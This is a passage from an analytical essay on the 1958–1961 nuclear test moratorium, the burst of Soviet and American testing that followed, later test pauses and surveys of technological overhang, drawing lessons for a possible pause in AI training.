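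Officials also feared that visible preparations would wreck the talks. In May 1961 General Austin Betts, who had succeeded Starbird, considered what the AEC would need to be able to test within a few days. It would have to buy equipment far in advance and dig more holes and tunnels. He warned that if the public found out, people might conclude that the United States was not negotiating in good faith. In June he saw no way to drill the holes quietly. Reporters toured the Nevada site on 8 July and wrote about the tunnels. At the end of the month Betts still had instructions to do nothing the press might notice. Ogle concludes that the country did very little physical work before the Soviets resumed testing, but that six months of planning made a quick return to testing possible.

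### Berlin and the end of the talks

Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, describe American policy as deeply ambivalent. The United States believed it needed nuclear weapons for its security, but it disliked depending on them and kept looking for ways to control them. Kennedy faced both pressures when he took office in January 1961. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, soon urged him to resume testing if the talks did not produce an agreement within weeks. He chose to try the talks again.

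When the talks reopened on 21 March, the United States made several concessions, but the Soviet Union withdrew its earlier acceptance of a single neutral administrator for the inspection system. It now wanted a committee of three, one from each bloc and one neutral, who would have to agree on major decisions, effectively giving the Soviet Union a veto. In May the United States and Britain reduced the number of yearly inspections they wanted from 20 to 12, but the Soviet Union held to three.

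France tested again on 25 April, and the chief Soviet negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, said that more French tests might force the Soviet Union to resume testing. Kennedy and Khrushchev met in Vienna on 3 and 4 June and made no progress. Khrushchev offered to drop the committee of three only if the test ban became part of talks on complete disarmament. Kennedy thought this would prolong the uninspected moratorium for years.

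They also clashed over Berlin. Khrushchev intended to sign a peace treaty with East Germany, and the Western powers refused to give up their position in West Berlin. On 13 August East Germany began closing the border inside the city. Kennedy sent more troops to the American garrison five days later.

Americans were meanwhile arguing about whether to test first. In a Gallup poll that July, supporters of resuming tests unilaterally outnumbered opponents by more than two to one. Kennedy asked a panel of scientists for advice, and it saw no urgent technical need to test. He then asked its members whether the United States should still go first if the Soviets had not been cheating and would respond to American underground tests by testing in the atmosphere. Foster, by then Livermore's director, said yes, but Bradbury said no, arguing that the Soviets could overtake a country that tested only underground.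 In early August Kennedy decided to prepare for underground tests but not to hold any until the world could see that he had done everything possible to get a treaty.

Kennedy's negotiator made a last offer in Geneva on 28 August, and the Soviet side rejected it immediately. On 30 August the Soviet government announced on the radio that it would resume testing. It accused the West of threatening war over Germany, said that the United States was about to test underground, and complained that France had been testing while the Soviet Union held back. The first explosion followed on 1 September at Semipalatinsk in Central Asia.

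### When and why the Soviet Union decided

On 7 September, American intelligence agencies approved an estimate of the Soviet decision to resume testing. The State Department's *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate* (1961) puts the decision "probably in late July" and says that preparations at the test sites had been under way for many months. It describes those preparations as contingent, so the Soviet Union had apparently begun preparing before it decided to test.

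Khrushchev's words fit this timing only loosely. At the end of July he told John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, that his scientists wanted to test a 100-megaton bomb and that the Berlin crisis had increased the pressure. He claimed he had so far put off the decision. Either he decided within the next few weeks or he was hiding a decision he had already made. The estimate was an outside judgment made in the first week after testing resumed, and the decision may have come earlier than estimated.

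There is less doubt that the Soviet Union prepared its tests in advance. It fired 45 shots in 65 days, 14 of them with yields above a megaton. In May 1961 Betts had estimated that the United States would need 6 to 12 months to prepare atmospheric tests in Nevada, and perhaps 18 to 24 months for comparable tests overseas. Unless Soviet engineers were far faster, they must have started work well before July, during the Geneva talks and probably before the Vienna meeting. Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen later wrote that the Soviets had done so, and that Kennedy was angry with himself for believing them.

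According to the American estimate, technical needs were a major and increasing influence on the Soviet decision to resume testing, and politics largely explained the timing. Soviet designers wanted to develop defenses against missiles, probably the most urgent need. They also wanted to test very large and very small weapons, use less nuclear material and get more yield from each pound of bomb. The West had taken a firm line on Berlin, and a show of strength would frighten the world. The announcement came two days before leaders of neutral countries met in Belgrade, and the Soviets probably hoped that alarm would lead those leaders to call for negotiations.

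The estimate adds that the Soviets had to decide in July or August whether to proceed "without the benefit of prior US resumption". They would presumably have preferred the United States to take the blame for resuming first. When Bradbury learned on 31 August that Washington wanted a test as soon as possible, he replied that it would be a national blunder to let the Soviets lure the United States into testing first.

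These two kinds of motive matter for the question of stored capability. Three years of untested designs give a country a technical reason to fire many shots quickly, which is what the overhang argument predicts. The wish to frighten an opponent could produce a similar burst with nothing stored up at all. The largest Soviet bomb, exploded on 30 October, seems to have served both purposes. The scientists had asked for such a test, and the government had advertised it in advance. It was meant to yield 50 megatons and, as Ogle puts it, "went a little large". (Foster's foreword to the same book gives 63 megatons.)

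### The American response

On 3 September Kennedy and Macmillan offered Khrushchev a ban on atmospheric tests that required no inspection. The Soviet Union tested again on the 4th and 5th, and Kennedy announced on the 5th that the United States would resume underground testing. "We couldn't possibly sit back and do nothing at all," he told Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations, who regretted the decision. Khrushchev rejected the offer on 9 September, saying it would let the West keep improving its weapons underground.

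The AEC had started work on 31 August, the day after the Soviet announcement. Livermore fired the first American shot on 15 September, and Los Alamos was due to fire the second a day later. Los Alamos could have been ready by the 10th or 11th, but according to Ogle, Kennedy wanted Livermore's shot first because observers outside the test site were more likely to notice it, and he did not want two on the same day.

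The AEC was short of coaxial cable, which carries measurements out of the ground in the instant before the explosion destroys the instruments. Its general manager warned that quick tests would use up the cable in stock and delay better experiments. The first American plan called for only 15 tests by mid-February 1962, while the Soviet Union conducted three times as many in just over two months. Radioactive contamination in the tunnels then slowed the American program further.

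Large weapons had to be tested in the atmosphere, and the United States had to rebuild its ability to do that. The State Department's *September 1961*, a list of documents from that month, records that on 29 September General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, recommended atmospheric tests. Bradbury advised trying underground tests first to learn their limits. On 2 November Kennedy announced that he had ordered preparations for atmospheric tests, but would approve the tests only if they were important to national defense and no other method would give the information in reasonable time.

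Eleven days later the laboratories brought 41 proposed shots to a planning meeting, 26 from Livermore and 15 from Los Alamos. By late November officials had cut the list to 24. The length of the original list suggests that three years without tests had left designers with many ideas to try, although some of these devices could have been tested underground if there had been time and room.

The atmospheric series, Operation Dominic, began in April 1962, almost eight months after the first Soviet test but less than six after Kennedy's order. This was much faster than the 18 to 24 months Betts had thought likely for a full series overseas. The United States dropped many of the bombs from aircraft near Christmas Island, a British territory in the Pacific, rather than at Eniwetok. Ogle thought the military would have used Eniwetok if it had kept the base there, but he was not sure that the tests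 would have started sooner or produced more information about weapons.

In a televised address on 2 March 1962, Kennedy announced a new series of American nuclear tests and argued against answering the Soviet tests with another moratorium and a promise to stay ready. He said that in a free society, top scientists will not keep preparing for an experiment that may never happen, and large laboratories cannot be kept fully ready while waiting for another country to break an agreement. On this view, a moratorium favors a closed society, which can prepare in secret.

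Ogle's account supports part of this argument. Secrecy was much harder for the Americans, and their Pacific organization broke up for lack of work. But most of the experienced people stayed at the laboratories, which had devices ready and fired underground within about two weeks. Officials had chosen to close the Pacific organization because they expected never to use it again. Better planning might have preserved more of it, but that would have required money and perhaps reduced trust at the Geneva talks.

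Britain did not test in 1961, and used the American site in Nevada when it resumed. Moore, in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, finds from the archives that the government was very reluctant to resume, and that neither the military nor the atomic scientists lobbied strongly for tests. Ministers found it convenient to call testing a technical necessity, but their main reason was to support the United States. British scientists were also working hard on ways to detect tests and verify a ban. So a weapons program does not always press to resume testing as soon as it can, even after three years in which untested ideas could accumulate.

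### How large the burst was

The counts show that testing rose sharply. Burr and Montford give the totals for 1953 to 1958 and for 1961 to 1962, and Ogle gives the totals for France and for the Soviet series of autumn 1961. The monthly averages are calculated from these totals.

| Period | Countries | Tests | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 to 1958 | United States, Soviet Union, Britain | 231, atmospheric only | About 3 |
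| 4 November 1958 to 31 August 1961 | United States, Soviet Union, Britain | None known | 0 |
| February 1960 to April 1961 | France | 4 | Less than 1 |
| 1 September 1961, for 65 days | Soviet Union | 45 | About 21 |
| September 1961 to December 1962 | United States, Soviet Union | More than 200 | More than 12 |

In the 16 months after the moratorium, the two superpowers tested about four times as often as all three nuclear powers had in the six years to the end of 1958. This more than made up for the halt in number of tests. At the earlier average of about 38 tests a year, there would have been about 154 in the four years from 1959 to 1962. The superpowers conducted more than 200, though they tested in only 16 of those 48 months.

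The comparison is rough. The earlier total leaves out underground tests, which makes the old rate look too low, but it also includes British tests, which has the opposite effect. A six-year average also hides any growth in testing before 1958. If the yearly number was already rising, some of the increase in 1962 would have happened without a moratorium.

Some of the tests rushed through in autumn 1958 would otherwise have taken place in 1959, so they raise the pre-moratorium average and make the later burst look smaller. They also gave the laboratories results to study during the halt and left fewer finished designs waiting when it began, so more of what the superpowers tested in 1961 and 1962 was probably new work done during the moratorium. Averaging the whole decade from 1953 to 1962, including the halt, removes the effect of the rush and gives more than 43 tests a year, still above the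 pre-moratorium rate.

Fear of another ban probably made the burst larger. In May 1961 Los Alamos was planning for testing that might end by 15 October. That October, American planners again worried that international pressure would soon bring a second moratorium. Kennedy's guidelines for the atmospheric series set a target of no more than three months. A laboratory that expects to have only a few months will test everything it can, including devices it might otherwise have held back for improvement. Some of the tests of 1961 and 1962 would therefore otherwise have taken place in later years, as would some of those in 1958.

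The expectation proved largely correct. On 5 August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It still allowed underground tests, which they continued to conduct routinely.

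## What the nuclear powers gained when they resumed testing

The superpowers tested much more often after the moratorium than before it, but they did not necessarily learn that much faster. They used some tests to try new ideas and others to check existing weapons or mainly to impress an opponent. Whether capability rose as sharply as the rate of testing depends on what each side learned and how much of it came from work done during the halt.

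### What the Bethe panel found

American scientists had to judge Soviet weapons from a distance. Aircraft collected fallout, and instruments recorded the tremors, heat, sound and light of the explosions, according to Time's *The Atom*. The Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group, a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe, met three times between November 1961 and January 1962 to work out what the Soviets had tested. All its other members came from Livermore and Los Alamos, which had an interest in resuming atmospheric tests. One of them, Foster, had urged Kennedy in the summer of 1961 to resume testing.

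The panel called Soviet weapons technology highly sophisticated. Twelve of the tests had yields of roughly 1.5 to 5 megatons, and the declassified part of the report comments on nine of them. The last column of the table is an inference from the panel's comments.

| Yields in megatons | What the panel concluded | Likely origin of the design |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6, 2.3 and 2.7 | Apparently proof tests of devices from 1958 | Before the halt |
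| 4.7 | Very similar to a device tested in 1958 | Before the halt |
| 1.5 and 2.0 | "Modest but significant improvements" on tests of 1958 | Before the halt, then improved |
| 2.9, 4.6 and 5.1 | Debris markedly different from the others | Probably work done during the halt |

A proof test checks that a weapon performs as its designers expect. It gives a country more confidence in a weapon it already has, but does not give it a new one. *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing*, an American intelligence estimate of 7 September 1961, suggested that the Soviets might want to check weapons they had stockpiled untested. It also rated new designs as very unlikely to reach Soviet forces within the next few months.

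Six of the nine tests therefore continued work from 1958, even though the Soviet Union had tested heavily just before it stopped. The panel found the other three devices impressive, and they suggest that Soviet designers also made real progress during the halt. The series released some capability that had built up during the moratorium and some that predated it.

The press described larger gains. Time reported that the Soviets had made giant strides in large thermonuclear weapons, were rapidly catching up in battlefield weapons and could now produce almost any warhead in the American arsenal. In early 1962 it also reported that they had passed the United States in some areas. These stories drew on a secret estimate that combined the panel's work with findings from the CIA, the Pentagon and the AEC. But the panel's own report says the Soviets would need more tests to match American technology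 in light weapons with yields below a megaton. When Kennedy heard the estimate, he asked his gloomy advisers what they had expected after all the Soviet tests.

The panel was more certain about the size of the explosions than about how the weapons worked. It lacked debris from some tests and had trouble interpreting a 25-megaton explosion. It asked for every possible effort to get better measurements from aircraft flying near future tests. Most of its conclusions about the weapons' weight remain secret, so outsiders cannot check the press's central claim that the Soviets were getting much more yield per pound of weapon.

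The Soviet Union tested again in 1962, at a rate the Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group likened to that of 1961. In February 1963 a government review body, the NSAM 205 Committee, considered the group's analysis of tests between about 100 kilotons and one megaton, and of two larger tests from December 1962. It concluded that the Soviets had somewhat improved their abilities below a megaton, but not in a way that mattered much militarily. The second intensive series apparently brought smaller gains than the first, at least in this range. That would make sense if the first series had used up the most valuable work stored up during the moratorium, though any program may find improvements harder to make as its weapons get better.

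### How the Soviets built a 50-megaton bomb in 112 days

The largest Soviet bomb shows how quickly a laboratory can turn earlier work into a usable device. In *An unearthly spectacle*, Wellerstein (2021) reconstructs the bomb's history partly from the memoirs of Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who managed the project, and the recollections of Victor Adamsky and Yuri Smirnov, who worked on the design.

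On 10 July 1961 Khrushchev told the weapons scientists at the Kremlin that he planned to resume testing that fall, so he had made this plan some weeks earlier than American intelligence believed. Sakharov argued that more tests were unnecessary, and Khrushchev furiously told him to stay out of politics. Someone at the meeting proposed a 100-megaton bomb, and Khrushchev seized on the idea. The Soviets exploded it at half strength on 30 October, 112 days later. The Bethe panel put the yield at 58 megatons.

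In less than four months, the team had to design a weapon far more powerful than any before it, make the parts and plan a test that the bomber crew could survive. But the project had a long head start:

- **1956:** Soviet engineers built a bomb that would have yielded perhaps 20 to 30 megatons. Officials postponed the test because they could not predict its effects well enough, and they later had the bomb dismantled. Its enormous casing, which had almost been too difficult for Soviet factories to make, stayed in storage.
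- **February 1958:** The laboratory successfully tested a more efficient type of weapon. The designers of the 1961 bomb used what they had learned from it.
- **May 1960:** Foreign newspapers speculated about gigantic bombs. Adamsky recalled that Sakharov and others checked whether the reports were plausible, and in doing so came up with the scheme they later used.

Only the last of these steps happened during the moratorium. The casing and the tested principle would have existed without it. The 112 days are therefore a good estimate of how long the final stage took once the scientists had permission, but developing such a weapon from the beginning takes longer.

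The hurry also left the designers uncertain. Near the end, one of Sakharov's colleagues concluded the bomb would not work as planned. Sakharov disagreed but lacked the mathematical tools to prove it, so he changed the design to reduce the risk, and the team made the changes only days before the test. The bomb worked. Leonid Feoktistov, a scientist at the rival Soviet laboratory, later dismissed it as an increase in size and weight. Adamsky, Smirnov and their colleague Yuri Trutnev replied that the design was far from simple and could easily have fallen short.

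The bomb had little military use. A blast's damage radius grows only with the cube root of its yield. A 10-megaton bomb does medium damage out to 9.4 miles, and a 100-megaton bomb out to 20.3 miles. The larger bomb does this damage over less than five times the area but weighs roughly ten times as much. Several smaller bombs do more damage for the same weight and are much easier to deliver. Air & Space's *King of the Bombs* says that the Soviets never intended the device as an operational weapon and built it to show that a 100-megaton bomb was possible. Sakharov hoped that such an extreme record might make this the last series of atmospheric tests.

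The United States also had the latent capability to build a similar bomb in 1961, but only Khrushchev had a political reason to do so. In October 1961 Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the AEC, told Kennedy that the country could have a 50- or 100-megaton weapon in its stockpile within six months to a year if the work got the highest priority. American bomber commanders had wanted a 60-megaton bomb since 1957. Yet Kennedy's government did not order a rush program, partly because it would have taken people from other work. By 1963 Seaborg estimated that the first production weapon would be ready in 1966, and the Limited Test Ban Treaty then effectively ruled out developing weapons of this size.

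### What the Americans learned without tests

By the spring of 1959, American officials and laboratory directors had a clear idea of how the halt would limit their work. Ogle records three conclusions from a meeting that May. Without tests, some new warheads would fall short of what the military wanted, especially in reliability and predictable yield. The laboratories could not develop longer-range ideas that might lead to very different weapons. The military could not learn more about the effects of nuclear explosions, above all at high altitude.

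Operation Dominic, the atmospheric series of 1962, addressed all three. Wellerstein counts more than 30 explosions. The Americans used some to try new kinds of weapon and others to study explosions in space and the electrical disturbances that nuclear weapons cause. They also fired a complete missile with a live warhead for the first time. Unanswered questions had accumulated during the moratorium, as well as designs. Learning how explosions affect radar or missiles may be very useful, but it does not improve a country's bombs.

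The best candidate for a major American advance is Ripple, a new type of weapon by the Livermore designer John Nuckolls. It promised much more yield for its weight, and the laboratory tested it three times in 1962. All three tests came within about 14 months of the end of the moratorium, so some of the theory probably dates from the halt. The timing alone cannot prove this, because a large weapon could be built quickly: the Soviets finished their largest bomb less than four months after Khrushchev approved it. By December 1962 Seaborg was presenting Ripple as one way to build a very high-yield American bomb, but the 1963 treaty ruled out that option too. If Ripple was capability built up during the halt, its release produced knowledge of what was possible but no weapon of this size.

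Computing was the other way to make progress without testing. *Early Computing and Its Impact on Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory* (Lokke, 2007) explains that hydrogen bombs were too complicated to design with mechanical calculators. When Ernest Lawrence and Edward Teller planned the Livermore laboratory in 1952, an electronic computer was at the top of their list. One of the earliest electronic machines, finished in 1945, could do in under a minute what took a person with a calculator a day or two. During the moratorium, designers could evaluate far more ideas by calculation than a decade before, but they still could not tell which of their calculations were wrong.

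### Weapons that failed when someone tested them

In 1959 two accidents with conventional explosive killed six people at Los Alamos, so the laboratory switched to a safer explosive in the W52, a warhead for an Army missile. The moratorium prevented a nuclear test of the new version. Scientists relied on computer calculations and experiments without a nuclear explosion, and they were so confident that they did not test the warhead right away when the moratorium ended. It entered the stockpile in April 1962. When Los Alamos tested it, it gave only a fraction of the expected yield, too little to be militarily acceptable. The laboratory then redesigned the warhead and tested it successfully within three months.

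*Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987) describes several other failures from this period. Livermore developed the W45 warhead partly during the moratorium, and an aged one later gave half its expected yield in a test. The same kind of aging affected six other weapon designs. Livermore also could not run the tests it needed to make the W47, the warhead of the Polaris submarine missile, safe against accidents by design, so it added a mechanical safety device. The device corroded, and a large and growing share of the warheads would have been duds.

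Miller and colleagues worked at Livermore and opposed tighter limits on testing. Members of Congress had asked the laboratory to let one of its physicists, Ray Kidder, study whether past weapon faults showed that the country had to keep testing. Livermore agreed but had Miller write a separate report. Miller and colleagues found that a third of the weapon designs introduced since 1958 had needed nuclear tests after deployment to resolve problems, and that testing had revealed the problem in three-quarters of those cases. They warned that without tests, weapons scientists' judgment could decline in as little as three to five years.

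Kidder reached the opposite conclusion in *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons* (1987). He reviewed the problems with 14 designs that opponents of a test ban often cited, and found that they had "little if any relevance" to keeping the weapons of 1987 reliable. He thought the country could rebuild those weapons without nuclear proof tests. In *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans*, a reply to another defender of testing, he argued that if the stockpile contained weapons that had not been thoroughly tested, the government should identify and correct them. Miller and colleagues answered the general point by saying that no weapon is ever thoroughly tested. The United States usually tested a design fewer than ten times, including tests during development, and could not cover every condition in which a weapon might have to work.

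The two sides disagreed about whether a country could maintain old weapons without testing, and experience since then favors Kidder. Miller wrote in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* that the United States had kept confidence in its stockpile since 1992 without any test that produced a nuclear yield. But most of those weapons were of designs that the laboratories had tested before they stopped. The W52 is evidence about how far designers can trust a change they make during a halt, which is a different problem. Even if the early failures no longer mattered in 1987, as Kidder argued, they are still just as important for judging what the United States gained in 1961.

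The number of new weapon designs is a rough measure of how much the burst of tests changed the arsenal. According to Miller and colleagues, seven new designs entered the American stockpile during the moratorium and ten more by 1964. Half of those ten developed problems that only further tests could resolve. By 1970 the stockpile contained only four designs newer than 1964. The United States therefore introduced designs somewhat faster after it resumed testing, but the increase was much smaller than the increase in tests. These counts don't measure how good each weapon was, and some warheads that entered service in 1962 came mostly from earlier work.

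### Whether either side would have been further ahead without the halt

In early 1958, before the moratorium, an Ad Hoc Working Group of American government scientists and officials could not agree on whether a halt to testing would be a net military advantage to the United States. The group thought the effect on the laboratories would depend on how long the halt lasted and whether laboratory staff believed it was permanent. It also expected Soviet weapons to improve somewhat through leaks and espionage, even if no one was testing.

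Both arsenals would probably have been more advanced in 1963 without the moratorium. Harold Brown said during the halt that Livermore was learning considerably less than it would have with tests. The Soviet Union used some of its 1961 series to test devices from 1958, which it could otherwise have tested in 1959. The American laboratories used part of their own series finding that warheads they had trusted did not work. In the stored-jump model, this is partial catch-up, because the burst recovered some of the missed progress but the evidence does not show either country moving ahead of where it would have been.

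The delay was probably much shorter than the three years without tests, because both countries kept designing and producing weapons. American advisers also doubted that more waiting would do much harm. *Memorandum of Minutes of the 490th Meeting of the National Security Council* (Bundy, 1961) records that John McCloy took the report of Kennedy's scientific panel to mean that the country could safely put off testing until 1962. In *DOD Study on Atmospheric Testing*, Kennedy's science adviser, Wiesner, saw no critical need for atmospheric tests. He quoted the panel's view that testing only underground would not seriously limit weapons development, though it would make some tests harder and more expensive. These men wanted to limit testing and the laboratories wanted to expand it, so neither group's estimate is enough to establish how large the loss was.

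The halt may have mattered more for the gap between the two countries. The United States entered it with better weapons, and during the halt Soviet designers could work toward what the Americans had already shown to be possible. The Soviet Union then finished its autumn series of atmospheric tests more than five months before the first American shot of Operation Dominic. Much of the catching up that alarmed Washington in January 1962 came from comparing the two countries when the Soviet Union had just finished a large series and the United States had barely restarted. If the Soviet Union had kept testing through 1959 and 1960, it might have closed the same gap gradually, but the United States would have been testing too.

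### What carries over to a pause in AI training

A nuclear test checks a design, whereas a training run produces the AI model itself, so some of the nuclear evidence is less worrying for AI than it looks and some is more worrying.

Researchers who could train only small AI models during a pause would sometimes misjudge how well a method would work at full scale, as Los Alamos misjudged the W52. The algorithmic overhang at the end of the pause would be smaller than they believed, and companies would lose time finding out which methods worked. Small training runs are probably a better guide than the experiments Los Alamos had, because a small model is a complete model that people can use and measure. A nuclear test ban that prohibited large explosions but allowed small ones would be a closer match to such a pause.

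Los Alamos put the W52 into service before it knew that the warhead did not work, but an AI company would usually notice that a new method had produced a weak model, because it could try the model before selling it. Dangerous behavior is harder to notice. A model could perform very well and still act badly in situations its developer had not tested, much as the W47 seemed sound until its safety device corroded. After a pause, a company in a hurry would have less time to look for such faults, and every copy of the model would share them.

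Many Soviet tests in 1961 confirmed that weapons the country could already build worked. A pause in AI training would not leave a similar backlog of finished models waiting to be tested, so more of the activity after it would produce new capability. A burst of ten large training runs could change what AI can do far more than ten proof tests changed the Soviet arsenal.

New AI capability would also reach practical use sooner than new nuclear weapons designs. American intelligence expected new Soviet designs to take more than a few months to reach the armed forces, while an AI company could use a new model to research the next one within days of finishing it.

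## What happened after other technologies were halted

The burst of nuclear testing in 1961 followed a single halt, which ended during a crisis over Berlin. In 2023, Heninger went through records of technological progress to find out whether other halts had ended the same way. He asked whether other technologies had ever had an overhang, and his short answer was "No".

### Heninger's search

Heninger looked for a technology that depends heavily on one input, as fast cars depend on engines. To count as an example, the technology had to be halted by something outside it, such as a law or a war, while the input kept improving. After the halt ended, the technology had to improve faster than before until it returned to its old trend.

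He used two collections of data. The Performance Curve Database, from the Santa Fe Institute, has 135 entries, most of which give a product's average cost and the quantity produced each year. The other has 21 case studies, most of which measure record performance. From these he had several hundred graphs. He picked out those with a clear trend, a pause and a rapid return to the trend, then looked for the cause of the pause. He also thought of things that governments had banned and later fully legalized.

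The graph that best fits a pause followed by complete catch-up shows how much data optical cables could carry over a given distance, but nobody had restricted the cables. The next generation needed three design changes at once, so it arrived late and brought a larger improvement. Particle accelerators also alternated between slow and fast progress, as physicists exhausted one design and moved to another. Heninger set both cases aside because the pauses had technical causes.

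He found only one pause that had an outside cause and was followed by faster growth. In 1939 the Second World War interrupted attempts to break the land speed record, while engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft. Drivers set no new record until 1947 and made little progress until 1963, when a jet-powered car took the record for the first time. Record speeds then rose extremely fast for two years, but they did not quite reach the trend of 1920 to 1940, and progress soon stalled again.

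The war explains only part of this pause. Private buyers could not easily get jet engines until after 1958, and few people were willing to pay for record attempts. The better engines therefore existed for many years before anyone used them to set a record.

Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, is another case where production costs might have fallen suddenly when the ban ended, because American industry became much more efficient in those years and other countries kept making alcohol. Heninger could not find production costs from before and after the ban, so he looked at consumption, which was lower afterward. The drop in consumption gives no sign of a sudden fall in costs, but it is weak evidence, because Prohibition ended during the Great Depression, when people had less to spend, and some of them may have lost the habit of drinking.

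### Why he expects no jump

Heninger thinks governments seldom end a ban completely. The coalition that won the ban still exists when the end date approaches, while the industry that opposed it has less money and influence. When a ban does end, stricter rules often replace it. In 1974 the National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. A conference at Asilomar in California replaced the halt with guidelines the next year. Some guidelines have since become looser, but researchers still face more rules than before 1974.

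A ban can also drive away investors and staff, because they can't be sure it will be temporary. Heninger expects money to come back quickly once a ban ends, but skilled people to come back slowly. He also expects the input to improve more slowly if the halted technology was a main source of demand for it, a point also made in the essay on overhang risk.

He uses nuclear power to illustrate how little people expect from ending restrictions. American reactors were getting cheaper to build in the 1960s, until tighter safety rules reversed the trend. Supporters of lighter rules hope to cut costs about tenfold, back to 1960s levels. If costs had kept falling as they did from 1963 to 1966, reactors would now be about a million times cheaper, and nobody expects lighter rules to achieve that. But four years of data are a poor basis for projecting sixty years ahead, so the example mainly shows that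 a full return to trend would be absurd in this case.

### Objections and the limits of the search

One reader replied that nuclear power does have an overhang, because engineers have developed several generations of better reactors that remain mostly unbuilt. If the rules were relaxed, the reader expected growth to be slow at first, while the industry rebuilt its workforce, mines and factories, and then to speed up. The cost of materials would still limit how cheap reactors could get. In the stored-jump model, the unused designs give this industry a positive J, but its T is long because it has lost other inputs it needs to build them.

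The land speed record is a small test of the earlier objection at AI Impacts that AI, unlike most technologies, has an input that keeps getting cheaper during a pause. Record-breaking cars had such an input in jet engines. The cars account for almost none of the demand for these engines, so a halt in racing had no effect on engine development. The record is the only case in the survey where growth sped up after an outside pause, as we would expect if the objection is right, though one case can't establish a rule. AI falls somewhere between these cars and technologies without such an input, since AI companies buy a large share of the chips they depend on.

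The survey is less conclusive than its number of graphs makes it look. A pause can test the idea only if it had an outside cause and later ended completely, and Heninger does not say how many of his graphs contain one. If a jump follows a share p of such pauses, the chance of finding no jumps among n pauses is (1 − p)^n. If half of all such pauses led to a jump and the hundreds of graphs contained only three, the chance of finding no jumps would still be one in eight. With 20, it would be about one in a million. The cases he describes suggest the number is much closer to three than to 20.

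The search also required a clear trend before the pause, and many of the series had none. Its data mostly cover cost, output and record performance, so it could easily miss a burst in how often people did something, such as testing weapons. The survey is good evidence that large jumps after a halt are uncommon in the history of technology. That could be because halts rarely produce them or because suitable halts are rare, and the graphs don't show which.

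Another reader suggested looking at expired patents. When the patent on an important input expires and its price falls, companies can suddenly use much more of it. Many such patents have known expiry dates, so researchers could use them to measure how quickly producers respond. This would not show what happens to an industry that has been halted for years.

### Later pauses in nuclear testing

Nuclear testing is a useful case because several countries stopped and restarted it. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* gives the number of tests by country and year, and the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, gives dates for the Soviet pauses. The Archive dates the end of the pause that began in 1985 to October 1987, but the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945* (1998) dates it to February 1987. February fits much better with the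 23 Soviet tests that year.

| Halt | What stopped | What continued | First years after | Compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1962 to March 1964 | Soviet tests | American tests, Soviet preparations to test underground | 9 tests in 1964, 14 in 1965 | Far below the 79 of 1962 |
| August 1985 to February 1987 | Soviet tests | American, French and British tests | 23 in 1987, 16 in 1988 | Average of 23 a year from 1981 to 1984 |
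| November 1989 to October 1990 | Soviet tests | American, French and British tests | 1 in 1990, then none | 7 in 1989, 16 in 1988 |
| April 1992 to September 1995 | French tests | Chinese tests | 6 in about five months, then none | 6 a year in 1990 and 1991 |
| Since September 1992 | American tests | Simulation and experiments without a nuclear yield | Not resumed | 6 in 1992, 18 in 1984 |

The pause that began in December 1962 led into the Limited Test Ban Treaty. The Soviet Union spent part of the pause preparing to test underground on a large scale, but its highest later annual total was 31 tests, in 1978 and again in 1979, compared with 79 in 1962. The treaty allowed only underground tests to resume, and these were slower because they need a tunnel or a deep shaft. When the previous moratorium ended, the same weapons program carried out 59 tests in four months, according to the official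 Russian count, which is higher than Ogle's.

In August 1985 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped nuclear testing again, hoping to reach an accommodation with the United States. The Americans kept testing, and in December 1986 the newspaper *Pravda* counted 24 American tests during the Soviet halt. When the Soviet Union resumed, it carried out 23 tests in about ten months, a yearly rate of about 27, the same as in 1984. It never made up the roughly 35 tests it would have conducted during the halt at its earlier average rate, and its number of tests fell in each of the next three years.

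The Soviet Union probably had enough ideas for a burst of tests in 1987 like the one in 1961, since it still had its laboratories and had watched the United States test for a year and a half. But its underground sites limited how many tests it could carry out quickly, whereas most of the 1961 series took place in the atmosphere. Its leaders also had less reason to want a burst, because Gorbachev was still seeking an agreement and announced another halt less than three years later. That halt ended with a single test on 24 October 1990, and the next halt became permanent.

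After its moratorium ended, France tested nuclear weapons at more than twice its earlier monthly rate. It had conducted six tests a year in 1990 and 1991, and then conducted six between September 1995 and 27 January 1996. But at the old rate it would have conducted about 20 tests during the moratorium, so it made up less than a third of them before it stopped for good. Negotiators had been working on a worldwide ban since 1994, and France signed it in September 1996. The approaching ban gave France a reason to quickly finish the tests it considered most important, much as the fear of another moratorium did for American planners in 1961.

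Counts of explosions are only a rough guide to what each country learned, and the Soviet figures also include explosions for civilian purposes, such as engineering projects. Even so, a country that came out of a pause with a large store of valuable ideas would probably test more often, and after 1962 only France clearly did.

### The 1963 safeguards

When Kennedy asked the Senate to approve the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963, the Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support depend on four safeguards. These were meant to keep the country ready to resume testing, which Kennedy had doubted a free society could do. The United States would run an active program of underground tests, maintain modern weapons laboratories, keep the facilities to resume atmospheric testing promptly, and get better at detecting foreign tests.

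The promise to test underground was the easiest to keep, because the people running the weapons programs wanted the tests anyway. The United States averaged 46 tests a year from 1964 to 1968, compared with 17 a year from 1953 to 1957, according to the Arms Control Association. Regular testing also kept the laboratories busy and gave their scientists a reason to stay.

Readiness for atmospheric tests had no such everyday use. The military kept a base for it on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific, where aircraft and crews at first practiced for a resumption. The effort shrank as a return to atmospheric testing became less likely, and Congress stopped funding it in 1993. The safeguard kept this force together much longer than its predecessor had lasted after 1958, but the force also disappeared for lack of use.

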